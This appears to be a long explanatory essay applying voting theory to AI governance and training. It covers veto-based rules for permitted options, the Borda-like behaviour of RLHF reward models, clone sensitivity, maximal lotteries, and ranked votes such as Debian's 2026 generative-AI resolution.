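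Six countries and ten companies signed that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which also lists four civil society groups. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

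Companies also choose between agreements. In late September, AI executives had signed an accord that Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes as "morally binding". According to Stan's *'This is a start'* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft did sign in Paris, where Meta did not.

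Nobody held a ranked vote on the Paris text, and we can't infer from a missing signature what the non-signer objected to. But when participation is voluntary, the most popular proposal may not achieve the most. Suppose ten developers rank three safety standards and six of them put the strictest first. That standard is the Condorcet winner, but if the other four developers leave, it covers only six. A weaker standard that all ten would sign might reduce the risk more, or it might be too weak to matter. We can't determine which from the rankings alone, especially if they leave out the option of no agreement.

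### Approving a set of options

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) develop a formal alternative. They look for the set of options that society should permit, rather than a single winner, and leave the final choice to a later stage. Each voter ranks the options and marks which ones are acceptable. The permitted set can contain all, some or none of the options. The paper is part of a project on aggregating safety preferences for AI, supported by the British research funder ARIA.

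*Hidden Consensus* shows that picking a single winner can discard responses that most annotators accept. Its annotators marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. The third response was the most widely accepted on only 14 of the 107 prompts, compared with 57 for the first and 36 for the second. But a majority accepted the third response on 73 prompts, nearly as many as for the other two (79 and 80). These figures don't show that the annotators belonged to groups with distinct values. Annotators accepted 65% of responses overall, and if each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority support, close to the actual 79%.

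Dong and colleagues give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

The simplest way to require sufficient support is to set an approval threshold, such as half of the voters. Dong and colleagues prove that a threshold is the only method that judges each option independently of the others, treats voters alike, treats equally valued options alike, and never excludes an option for gaining approval. But a threshold of half would permit A in the example if the 60 approve it, whatever A does to the other 40.

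For clearly better options, they require that if there are options everyone accepts, only those options can pass. To ensure this, they change how votes count between two options. A voter who accepts both counts for neither. A voter who accepts only one counts for that one, and a voter who accepts neither counts for whichever they prefer. The method then keeps the smallest set of options that all beat every option outside it, which they call the disapproval Smith set. If the 60 accept A and B and the 40 accept only B, B beats A by 40 to 0, even though 60 people prefer A.

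### The Disapproval Veto Core

To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981, which gives each group of voters the power to veto a share of the options proportional to its size. Moulin proved that if every group had more veto power than this, the groups could end up vetoing every option. Majorities keep considerable power too, since any simple majority can veto half of the options (*Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, 2018).

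Under Dong and colleagues' version, the Disapproval Veto Core, a group S out of n voters can block an option if it meets two conditions:

- The share of all options that every member of S ranks above it is greater than 1 − |S|/n, where |S| is the number of people in the group.
- Every member of S finds it unacceptable.

Suppose that in the example with 100 people, each person accepts only their first choice.

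| Option | Group | Options they all rank higher | Share | Share must exceed | Can they block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The 40 | B and C | 0.67 | 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 | Yes |
| B | The 60 | A | 0.33 | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 | No |
| C | The 60 | A and B | 0.67 | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 | Yes |

Each group in effect strikes out its last choice, which leaves B. Larger groups can block options more easily. With three options, a group needs more than a third of the voters to block one that all its members rank last. If seven of the 40 found A tolerable, the remaining 33 could not block it.

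To veto an option, the members of a group must also agree on which options are better. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, show that without this requirement voters can veto every option. If one voter ranks A over B over C and another ranks C over B over A, each can veto their last choice, and together they can veto B, the compromise, because each prefers something else to it.

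The Disapproval Veto Core accounts for intensity only by whether each voter considers an option acceptable or unacceptable. Someone who is mildly annoyed by an option and calls it unacceptable counts as much as someone whom it would seriously harm.

### Weighting vetoes by approval

In the example, the Disapproval Veto Core permits B even though 60 of the 100 voters reject it. One remedy is to double everyone's veto power. This guarantees that at least half of the voters accept every permitted option, but it also doubles the power of very small groups.

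Dong and colleagues prefer an approval-weighted version, which divides a group's size by the number of people who accept the option instead of by the whole electorate. The group can block the option if the result is greater than 1 minus the share of options that all its members rank higher. Suppose 30 people rank A last of three options and reject it, while the other 70 accept it. The threshold for blocking A is 0.33. Under the original version the 30 cannot block it, because 30/100 is 0.30. Under the approval-weighted version they can, because 30/70 is 0.43. If more people reject an option than accept it, those who reject it can always block it.

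The next table shows how many of 100 voters must reject an option and rank it last to block it, if everyone else accepts it.

| Number of options | Approval threshold of half | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-weighted version | Doubled veto power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 34 | 26 | 17 |
| 10 | 51 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 51 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The approval-weighted version also avoids a relative of the no-show paradox. Suppose 34 of 100 people are just enough to block A in favor of C under the Disapproval Veto Core, which requires more than a third of voters. Two more people then arrive who also reject A but rank C even lower, so they don't count toward the block. The original 34 are now exactly a third of the voters, and A passes because two more people who reject it took part. The approval-weighted version ignores the newcomers because they don't accept A.

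Dong and colleagues found this paradox under doubled veto power in 31 of 319 cases involving AI responses and 56 of 60 involving kidney allocation. Graham-Squire and McCune found a no-show or other truncation paradox in only one of their 182 IRV elections. The two sets of data are very different, but vetoes can clearly produce paradoxes too.

### Results on five data sets

Dong and colleagues tested these methods on five data sets. In CoVal, from OpenAI, annotators ranked four AI responses to each ethical prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable. The political data came from nine surveys. For the kidney data, 301 people reported how much weight they gave to eight features of transplant recipients, and Dong and colleagues used those weights to calculate how each person would rate 100 simulated recipients per case. The Moral Machine data treated 137 countries as voters on 100 policies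 for self-driving cars. The synthetic data had 50 simulated voters and five options per case.

| Data set | Cases | Disapproval Veto Core permits an option that fewer than half accept | Approval threshold of half permits an option that a minority could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Political | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 347 | 115 |

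The approval-weighted version has no failures of either kind by definition, so the experiments measure how often the other methods break these principles, not whether people would be happier with the results. Dong and colleagues also leave out cases where a method permits nothing, so it cannot fail these tests by blocking every option.

CoVal is the closest of the five to AI training. On 16% of its prompts, the approval threshold permitted a response that a minority could have blocked. This probably overstates how common the problem is, since Dong and colleagues discarded every prompt on which nobody flagged a response. Even so, 175 of the remaining 319 prompts had at least one response that nobody had flagged. On 132 of those 175 prompts, the approval-weighted version also permitted responses that somebody had flagged. Adding the disapproval Smith set as a second filter removed all of those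 responses.

In 68 of 100 synthetic cases where voters and options had positions on a line, the approval threshold permitted an option that a minority could block. When they had positions on a two-dimensional map, this happened in two of 100 cases. An electorate can therefore be free of cycles and still have minorities with strong grounds for a veto.

Adding up the strength of voters' preferences did not reliably protect minorities either. Dong and colleagues tried permitting any option whose average value to voters exceeded their average threshold for acceptability. In 27 of the 60 kidney cases, this method permitted options that a minority could block, because large enough benefits to some voters can outweigh harm to others.

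### The majoritarian reply

Defenders of majority rule can answer that a veto favours whatever is already in place. If each person in the original example accepts only their first choice, the approval-weighted version permits nothing, because the 40 block A, the 60 block B, and nobody accepts C. The existing arrangement continues, even if almost everyone would prefer B to it. For AI, that could mean leaving a harmful policy in force because people can't agree on a replacement.

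The danger grows with the number of options. Suppose ten people are choosing among 11 options. For each of the first ten options, nine people accept it and one ranks it last, a different person each time. Everyone rejects the eleventh option and ranks it second to last. Moulin's original method lets each person veto their last choice, which leaves only the option that everyone rejects. The approval-weighted version blocks that option too, so it permits nothing. This is a serious problem for a chatbot if every possible response counts as a separate option.

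Vetoes also give voters a reason to exaggerate. If the 60 prefer the status quo to B, they can call B unacceptable even if they could accept it. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful. Ianovski and Kondratev show that a pessimistic voter, who judges a set of possible winners by the worst of them, can efficiently compute how to manipulate Moulin's method. As with strategic voting under IRV, such manipulation is easier for a few companies that know each other's positions.

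Whoever writes the list of options can also weaken a veto. Suppose A's supporters add an option D that the 40 like even less than A. The 40 now rank only two of the four options above A. That share, 0.50, is below the 0.60 they need to block an option under the Disapproval Veto Core, so they can block D but not A. The approval-weighted version is harder to defeat this way, but adding three options like D would do it.

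A proportional veto also needs a defensible count of the parties. If each of the 16 countries and companies that first signed the Paris Call had one vote in a choice among three proposals, the six governments would make up 37.5% of the voters. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, they could block a proposal that they all rejected and ranked last. Counting the four civil society groups as well would reduce the governments' share to 30%, which is too small to block it. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2023) allows voters to have different weights, but someone still has to choose them.

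A proportional veto also may not keep an important party from leaving. In a group of 16 considering three proposals, a single member could not block any of them, even if that member were the United States or China and the agreement would achieve little without it. Giving each indispensable party a full veto might keep them all in, but could make the agreement very weak. The French safety group CeSIA has already criticised the Paris Call, which sets no shared limits on risk, as too weak.

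Majority comparisons may also protect minorities better than the 60–40 example suggests. The disapproval Smith set uses these comparisons, with an adjustment for acceptability, and does not guarantee minorities a veto. Still, in the 448 cases outside the synthetic data, it never permitted an option that a minority could block, and it did so in only 24 of the 600 synthetic cases.

A Condorcet winner is often the compromise option. In Alaska's special election, about a third of the ballots ranked Palin last and about a third ranked Peltola last, but only 4% ranked Begich, the Condorcet winner, last. That made him by far the hardest of the three to veto. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last, and an option at one end can be the Condorcet winner only if more than half of the voters rank it first. A minority can therefore have grounds to veto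 the Condorcet winner only when a single faction is large enough to win every vote on its own.

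## Whether AI training uses a rule with these failures

The failure rates from American and Scottish elections apply to counts by elimination. AI developers usually combine preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which does not eliminate responses in rounds or transfer second choices. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) call RLHF the standard approach to aligning the most advanced models and say it has poor social choice guarantees. Its weaknesses differ from IRV's because, in its simplest form, RLHF follows the Borda rule.

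### How comparisons become scores

A reward model learns from annotators' recorded choices between pairs of responses. If it gives each response y a score r(y), the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a predicted chance that a person will prefer y to z:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

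The developer then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut, minimises the same kind of loss without a separate reward model.

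The Bradley–Terry formula treats disagreement as noise around one set of scores that everyone shares. If annotators really want different things, the formula still gives each response one score, which combines their conflicting preferences into a single ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses in general as implicit rules for combining preferences, often ones that nobody has examined as such.

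### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Suppose a reward model can assign any score to any response, and the developer knows what share of people prefer each response in every pair. The best-fitting scores then rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated the theorem for RLHF.

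The proof is short. Raising r(y) raises the predicted chance that y beats each other response. This improves the fit if y's average predicted win rate is below its actual one, and worsens it if the prediction is already too high. At the best fit, the two averages must therefore be equal:

average over z of P(y beats z), as observed = average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

The left-hand side, the observed average, is the Borda score. If a comparison of y with itself counts as a tie, the right-hand side is the same function of r(y) for every response, and it always increases with r(y). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r(y).

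The fit has to match each response's average but not the result for any particular pair, so it can predict the wrong winner between two responses.

### Five annotators and three responses

Suppose three annotators rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. The proportions are the same as in the earlier example of 60 voters against 40, so A is again the Condorcet winner and the IRV winner.

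A's average is 0.6, because 60% prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. B gets only 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 0.7. C's average is 0.2. B therefore gets the highest score. If A's score is set to 0, the best fit gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24, which leads to these predictions:

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
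| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A's two predictions average 60%, as they should, but the model wrongly predicts that B beats A. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40% and have the higher score. Everyone prefers B to C, so nobody ranks C first, but including C still changes the winner from A to B.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same profile in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, with colours as the options. Three of the five people like blue best, but a model trained by standard RLHF would favour red. The researchers consider this counterintuitive, but someone who objects to majorities overruling minorities might welcome it, since nobody ranks red last.

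The reward model does not always favour the compromise, however. If the developer replaces C with a response D that all five annotators rank immediately below A, A's average rises to 0.8 and B's falls to 0.4, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Whether the reward model favours the majority's choice or the compromise therefore depends on which other responses the developer happens to include.

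The result also affects the chatbot less sharply than an election result would. If the chatbot originally gave A, B and C equally often, then after training with β = 1 it would give B 51% of the time and A 38%. With β = 10, it would give B about 95% of the time. The effect of a slight lead in the Borda scores therefore depends on how hard the developer trains the chatbot to pursue the reward.

### Borda's record on real ballots

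No American government elects its officials by the Borda rule, but researchers can apply it to ballots from IRV elections. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* applies five versions of the rule to 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023, of which 419 had a Condorcet winner. The versions differ in how they treat unranked candidates and how much extra weight they give to high rankings. Its spoiler rates cover only the 396 elections with ten or fewer candidates.

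| Version | How it awards points | Condorcet failures | Spoiler effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | Unranked candidates share the leftover points | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Untreated | Unranked candidates get nothing | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Modified | Shorter ballots also give fewer points to ranked candidates | 5.5% | 9.6% |
| Quadratic | Gaps between ranks grow towards the top | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Exponential | Each rank is worth twice the next | 2.6% | 4.8% |

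The averaged version is closest to the reward model's rule, because sharing the leftover points amounts to counting a missing preference as a tie. Its failure rate corresponds to missing the Condorcet winner in 13 of 419 elections. The same data include IRV's two well-known failures, Alaska and Burlington. If those are its only failures, IRV missed the Condorcet winner in 0.5% of elections, about a sixth as often as the averaged version.

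All five versions elect Begich in Alaska and Montroll in Burlington, because under Borda a candidate benefits from being many voters' second choice. Borda fails in other elections, such as the 2022 race for District 6 of the Alaska House of Representatives between the Republican Sarah Vance and two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant. Vance had 52% of the first choices and beat Flora head to head by 5,001 to 4,393. But the averaged version elects Flora, whose average is 59.6% to Vance's 59.1%.

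Bryant corresponds to C in this race. She had only 351 first choices, but 2,118 of Flora's voters ranked her second and Vance last, which lowered Vance's average. Most of Vance's voters ranked nobody else, so they lowered Flora's average less. Without Bryant, Vance wins. A candidate with a majority of first choices always wins under IRV but can lose under Borda, though this happened under the averaged version in only one of the 228 elections that had such a candidate.

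As with IRV, the overall rate depends on how many contests were lopsided. Excluding the 228 elections with a majority winner leaves 12 failures in 191, or 6.3%. The rate for AI feedback could be higher or lower, depending on how closely people divide and which responses they compare. But these figures are a better starting point than IRV's for a developer estimating how often standard training overrules a majority.

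### Near-duplicate responses

A ballot usually lists each candidate once, but the responses that annotators compare often come from a language model, which may produce many slightly different versions of the same answer. Each version counts as a separate option in the Borda average.

Suppose the developer adds more versions of A to the five-annotator example. The annotators split evenly between these versions and otherwise treat each exactly like A.

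| Versions of A | Average for each version of A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Every new version adds a comparison that B loses by 3 to 2. With four versions, A overtakes B. Extra versions of C would help B instead, because B beats all of them unanimously. The highest-scoring answer can therefore depend on the number of paraphrases in the sample, which has nothing to do with anyone's preferences.

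IRV doesn't have this problem if voters rank the copies next to one another. When one copy is eliminated, its ballots pass to another, and the last copy left has the votes the original would have had.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicate responses. Their remedy gives each response a weight based on how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the sample. Ten close paraphrases then share roughly the weight that one would have had alone. In a test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the standard method's scores significantly more than the weighted method's.

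The remedy requires a way to measure how similar two responses are. Two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" might score as similar on a measure based on wording, although the difference would matter very much to a patient.

### Majority labels and single labels

Many developers give the reward model only the majority's choice, not how the annotators split. If three out of five annotators prefer A to B, the developers record only that A won. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns Borda into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

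In the five-annotator example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A now gets the highest score. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the Copeland rule picks it, because no other option can win every contest. (The fit needs a penalty on large scores here, since otherwise it would push A, B and C apart without limit. Procaccia and colleagues show that such a penalty leaves the Borda order intact, and Copeland is just Borda applied to the majority labels.)

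A routine decision about how to clean the data can thus replace one voting rule with another. The drawback is that majority labels hide how close each contest was. A 51–49 split produces the same label as a unanimous choice, and the two annotators who rank A last have no effect on the labels.

Often, only one person judges each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does elect the Condorcet winner in this case. This is because a single label makes the observed win rate either 0% or 100%, as majority labelling does.

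However, if each pair gets only one label, the option that wins all its comparisons may not be the population's Condorcet winner. Suppose the developer picks one of the five annotators at random for each of the three pairs, with repeats allowed. A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). B always beats C and has a 40% chance of beating A, so B is slightly more likely than A to win both of its comparisons. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle, although the five annotators' majorities do not. If the reward model learns from many similar prompts, it in effect pools these single labels, which restores the 60–40 splits and therefore the Borda ranking.

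### When responses share parameters

Raising an option on some ballots can never hurt it under the Borda rule, because its average goes up, the options it overtakes go down, and the other averages stay the same. IRV's best-known paradox therefore cannot occur in the idealised reward model. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove the stronger result that, in Bradley–Terry models with a free score for each response, adding a comparison that y wins never reduces y's lead over any other response.

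Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, because they have to score responses they have never seen. They calculate all scores from a shared set of parameters, so a change meant for one response affects others. The theorem therefore no longer applies exactly, and Bareilles and colleagues find that monotonicity can fail too. They trained six small Llama models on a standard preference dataset and compared scores before and after each training step. Sometimes a step lowered the score of the response that annotators preferred.

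*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) finds that even very simple models can behave this way. Suppose a reward model scores each answer by multiplying its length by a positive weight, and an annotator prefers a 100-word answer to a 200-word one. To fit this choice, training reduces the weight, which lowers the score of both answers.

The longer answer's score falls more, so the gap between the two still moves in the right direction. Bareilles and colleagues prove that the gap moves this way in a wide class of methods, provided the new comparison has a small weight and training has settled at a well-behaved minimum. But a third response could still overtake the one the annotator preferred. This effect resembles an upward monotonicity failure, though it comes from how the model generalises, not from the order of elimination. Bareilles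 and colleagues tracked scores during training, so their experiments don't show how often a top-ranked response would lose its place in a finished model.

Shared parameters can also make a reward model contradict a unanimous preference, which the Borda rule never does. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) first proved this for linear reward models, which score a response by adding up its features with fixed weights. It showed that for Bradley–Terry and many similar losses, the best-fitting linear model can score one response above another even when everyone prefers the second.

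Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the problem in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with an example that needs only one annotator. In a version with numbers that fit their conditions, each response has two features, and the annotator gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1.

| Response | Features | Annotator's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
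| a | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| c | (−0.05, 0.05) | 0.025 | −0.05 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The annotator prefers a to c and c to b. The squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature, so almost all of the weight goes on that feature. This makes a's lead over b and c as large as possible, but it puts c below b. That mistake adds little to the loss because b and c are so similar that their scores hardly differ.

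Real training may have no explicit limit on the weights, but disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. If some people prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, a large gap between their scores in either direction makes somebody's choice very improbable under the model. Training therefore keeps the gaps small and puts them where they most improve the overall fit.

More flexible models don't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both unanimity and agreement with consistent majorities can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with two features and three voters. Unanimity can also fail for simple neural networks with one hidden layer, within suitable limits on their parameters. But their polynomial examples need more responses as the degree rises, from eight at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10, and they position those responses deliberately to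 produce the failures. The theorems show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen in the much larger networks that developers use.

Hollender and Kraiczy treat the principles that a developer wants an AI to follow, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Unanimity is much more likely among three principles than among thousands of people. If the rule failed, it would give a higher reward to a response that is worse by every one of the developer's principles.

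They find that a linear model respects unanimity, under suitable assumptions, if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the pairs are all equally far apart. It can still contradict consistent majorities. Ge and colleagues change the rule instead of the data. They adapt the Copeland rule to rankings that a linear model can represent, and never place a response above one that everyone prefers to it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this rule respects unanimity and consistent majorities that a linear model can represent, and is monotone for the winner.

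A linear model can also produce something like a centre squeeze. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) places four responses at 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 on a single feature and makes the one at 1.5 the Condorcet winner. The feature could be caution, if most people want a fairly cautious answer but not the most cautious one. A linear score either rises or falls along the whole scale, so the top score always goes to a response at one end, never to the one at 1.5, however many people prefer it. The paper proposes a method that guarantees the Condorcet winner the highest score, but only when the model can represent a solution.

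### Randomising over cycles

No set of scores can match all the majorities if they form a cycle. Liu and colleagues argue that they almost always will when a few people judge many responses. A chatbot could instead vary its responses according to a maximal lottery, a voting rule that gives each response a probability rather than picking a single winner.

To define it, let M(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities p to the responses so that, for every rival z,

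sum over y of p(y) × M(y, z) ≥ 0

No rival response has a positive average margin against a random draw from the lottery. Such a lottery always exists, and it is the best strategy in a game where two players each secretly choose a response and the winner's payoff is the size of the majority that prefers the winner's response.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so in the five-annotator example it picks A with or without C. When three options form a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the Minneapolis race, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 19. A maximal lottery would elect Worlobah with 71% probability, Arab with 23% and Gordon with 6%.

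A lottery is easier to accept for a chatbot, which answers the same question thousands of times, than for choosing a council member. The variety in its answers reflects a real lack of agreement. Standard RLHF would probably favour one response in a cycle because of small accidents in training, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out.

The lottery avoids Condorcet failures but not every paradox. It can violate monotonicity, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) extends to random rules by requiring that moving an option up in some rankings not lower its probability. Suppose 50 Minneapolis voters who ranked Gordon just above Arab had swapped the two. Arab's margin over Gordon would have grown from 225 to 325, but Arab's probability would have fallen from 23% to 17.5%. Gordon is the only candidate who beats Worlobah, so when Gordon loses to Arab by more, the lottery gives a higher probability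 to Worlobah, who beats Arab. This can't happen to a Condorcet winner, since extra support leaves it the Condorcet winner.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training. The developer fits a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer, without requiring the predictions to come from a single score per response. The developer then trains the chatbot against versions of itself to produce responses that people would prefer to its opponent's. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this approximates a maximal lottery. In their controlled experiments, the method followed majority preferences, handled cycles and ignored irrelevant options better than standard RLHF.

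Nash learning only partly solves the problem of near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies leave a maximal lottery's result unchanged, but near-copies can alter the probabilities, however small the differences. In practice, training also penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its original behavior, so the result lies somewhere between that behavior and the lottery. The chatbot therefore may not always give the Condorcet winner, even when there is a clear one.

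## Whether parties to AI decisions resemble an electorate

A few organisations, rather than thousands of annotators or millions of voters, make many of the decisions about AI. Companies agree on safety commitments, governments negotiate declarations, and advisory panels bring both together with academics and civil society groups. Evidence from elections could still apply to these groups if they resemble electorates in the ways that keep paradoxes rare. The important features are the number of voters, where the options come from, whether views fall along a single spectrum, and whether anyone gains by misreporting their views.

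### Small groups, ties and cycles

The largest collection of small ranked votes comes from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a poll. Of the 22,309 polls that Todd and Volić examined, 73.6% had a Condorcet winner. Those polls averaged nine options, 33 ballots, and nearly seven ballots per option, while the American elections in the same paper averaged more than 17,000 voters per candidate.

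Andrew Myers, who runs the service, analyzed non-political polls in 2024 and found a Condorcet winner in 83% of those with at least 10 votes and 98.8% of those with at least 300, according to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*. The second figure is about the same as the Scottish rate, although the average Scottish election had over 5,000 voters. A few hundred voters may therefore be enough to make a Condorcet winner this likely, unless large polls also differ from small ones in some other way, such as being about less divisive subjects.

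These percentages don't separate cycles from ties, so 26% is an upper limit on the share of polls that lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle. In very small groups, ties could easily be the main reason. Two voters can't produce a cycle, but they have a Condorcet winner only if they share a first choice. Four voters ranking three options can't produce a cycle either. Each of the cycle's three majorities would need at least three voters, or nine votes in all, but a single ranking can agree with at most two of the majorities, so four voters can supply only eight. Under impartial culture, four voters ranking three options still have a Condorcet winner only 44% of the time, compared with 94% for three voters, and ties cause all of the four-voter failures.

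Ties become less common as groups grow, but slowly. If each of the six countries and ten companies that first signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026 were equally likely to prefer either of two proposals, they would split eight to eight about 20% of the time. With 300 voters, a tie would happen 4.6% of the time. A casting vote can settle a tie between two proposals without overruling a majority, whereas settling a cycle always overrules one. But in a group that ties often, whoever holds the casting vote has a great deal of power.

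Adding companies and governments to a panel may not make cycles rarer, as Myers's figures suggest it would. Regenwetter and colleagues' samples showed that more voters make cycles rarer when the voters come from a population with a consistent majority order. A new government brings its own interests rather than being drawn from such a population, so it could create a cycle as easily as remove one.

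### When the voters write the options

In August 2026, developers at Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, voted by ranked ballot on whether contributors may use generative AI. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) lists eight proposals and "None of the above". The final tally records 425 ballots from an electorate of 1,045 (Debian, 2026). Debian counts the ballots with a Condorcet completion method.

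Developers drafted the proposals themselves, and nobody had shortened the list. Each proposal had between 6 and 17 seconders. Some people helped put rival policies on the ballot. For example, the developer who proposed allowing AI-assisted work under certain conditions also seconded two competing proposals, one of which won. The options ranged from a ban written into Debian's Social Contract, one of its founding documents, to a statement that neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. They also differed on whether contributors must disclose AI use, and one proposal was mainly about the climate.

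The table lists the options in the order that the majorities put them.

| Option | Votes for and against it, compared with the next option | Winner's votes for and against, compared with this option |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible use, with disclosure encouraged | 203–148 | – |
| Allow AI-assisted work with conditions | 178–173 | 203–148 |
| Cautious approach, avoiding AI where practical | 189–164 | 210–130 |
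| Accept AI in Debian's own work, with rules | 228–164 | 232–115 |
| Avoid AI because of the climate | 179–148 | 244–154 |
| No AI output in direct contributions | 213–192 | 251–139 |
| None of the above | 230–176 | 281–126 |
| Reject AI as far as practical | 213–88 | 272–127 |
| Ban through the Social Contract | – | 287–115 |

Each option beats every option below it in all 36 pairwise comparisons, so there is a Condorcet winner and no cycle. A cycle among the second, third and fourth options would have required only about 16 voters to change sides: three to reverse the result between the second and third, and 13 to reverse the result between the third and fourth. That cycle would not have affected the winner, which would have lost to the runner-up only if 28 voters had changed sides.

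This contest also had no option that was the sole first choice of a majority. Only 203 of the 425 people ranked the winner above the runner-up, so at most 203 can have had it as their sole first choice, and the limit for every other option is lower. A race like this would have belonged among the 182 that Graham-Squire and McCune studied. The pairwise totals aren't enough to determine whether IRV would have chosen the same policy, because that depends on the order of elimination.

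The vote is a counterexample to the idea that an open list of options, without parties or primaries, usually leads to a cycle. But it is only one vote, and Debian's developers have more in common than companies and governments do. They work on the same project and have settled disputes this way for years. Debian's electorate is also in the size range where Myers found a Condorcet winner in nearly every poll.

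In most other exercises, the organisers write the options. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that each represent one person in a policy discussion. They first had agents for simulated people draft rules for groups of AI agents working together. In 1,000 such discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest possible round, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the text. To get lasting disagreement, the researchers had to change the task. They chose four priorities for each topic and had the agents divide a fixed budget among them.

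Language models may be more agreeable than real negotiators. But negotiators also look for wording that everyone can sign, and if they find it, they don't need to vote. Voting paradoxes become possible once somebody sets a list of distinct options. Whoever sets the list can influence how much conflict appears and which option wins.

### Nine parties and three proposals

The economist Duncan Black proved in the 1940s that single-peaked preferences cannot produce a cycle. The web page *Condorcet cycles* gives his theorem as a reason to expect fewer cycles in real elections than in random ones. According to the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, voters' preferences in partisan elections largely line up from left to right.

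Two invented panels show what this would mean for a decision about AI. Nine parties rank three proposals for regulating the most capable models, listed here from least to most strict: transparency reports (T), a licence for each developer (L), and an outright pause (O).

| First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|
| 3 rank L over T over O | 4 rank T over L over O |
| 3 rank T over O over L | 3 rank O over L over T |
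| 3 rank O over L over T | 1 ranks L over T over O |
| | 1 ranks L over O over T |

In the first panel, L beats T, T beats O, and O beats L, each by six to three, which makes a majority cycle. The cycle exists because three parties put T first and L last, although L is the middle option on strictness alone. A group might reasonably choose that ranking if it worries about large companies gaining power and thinks that licences would shut out small developers, while a pause would at least stop everyone. It is judging the proposals on two issues, and no single line can represent the whole panel's preferences.

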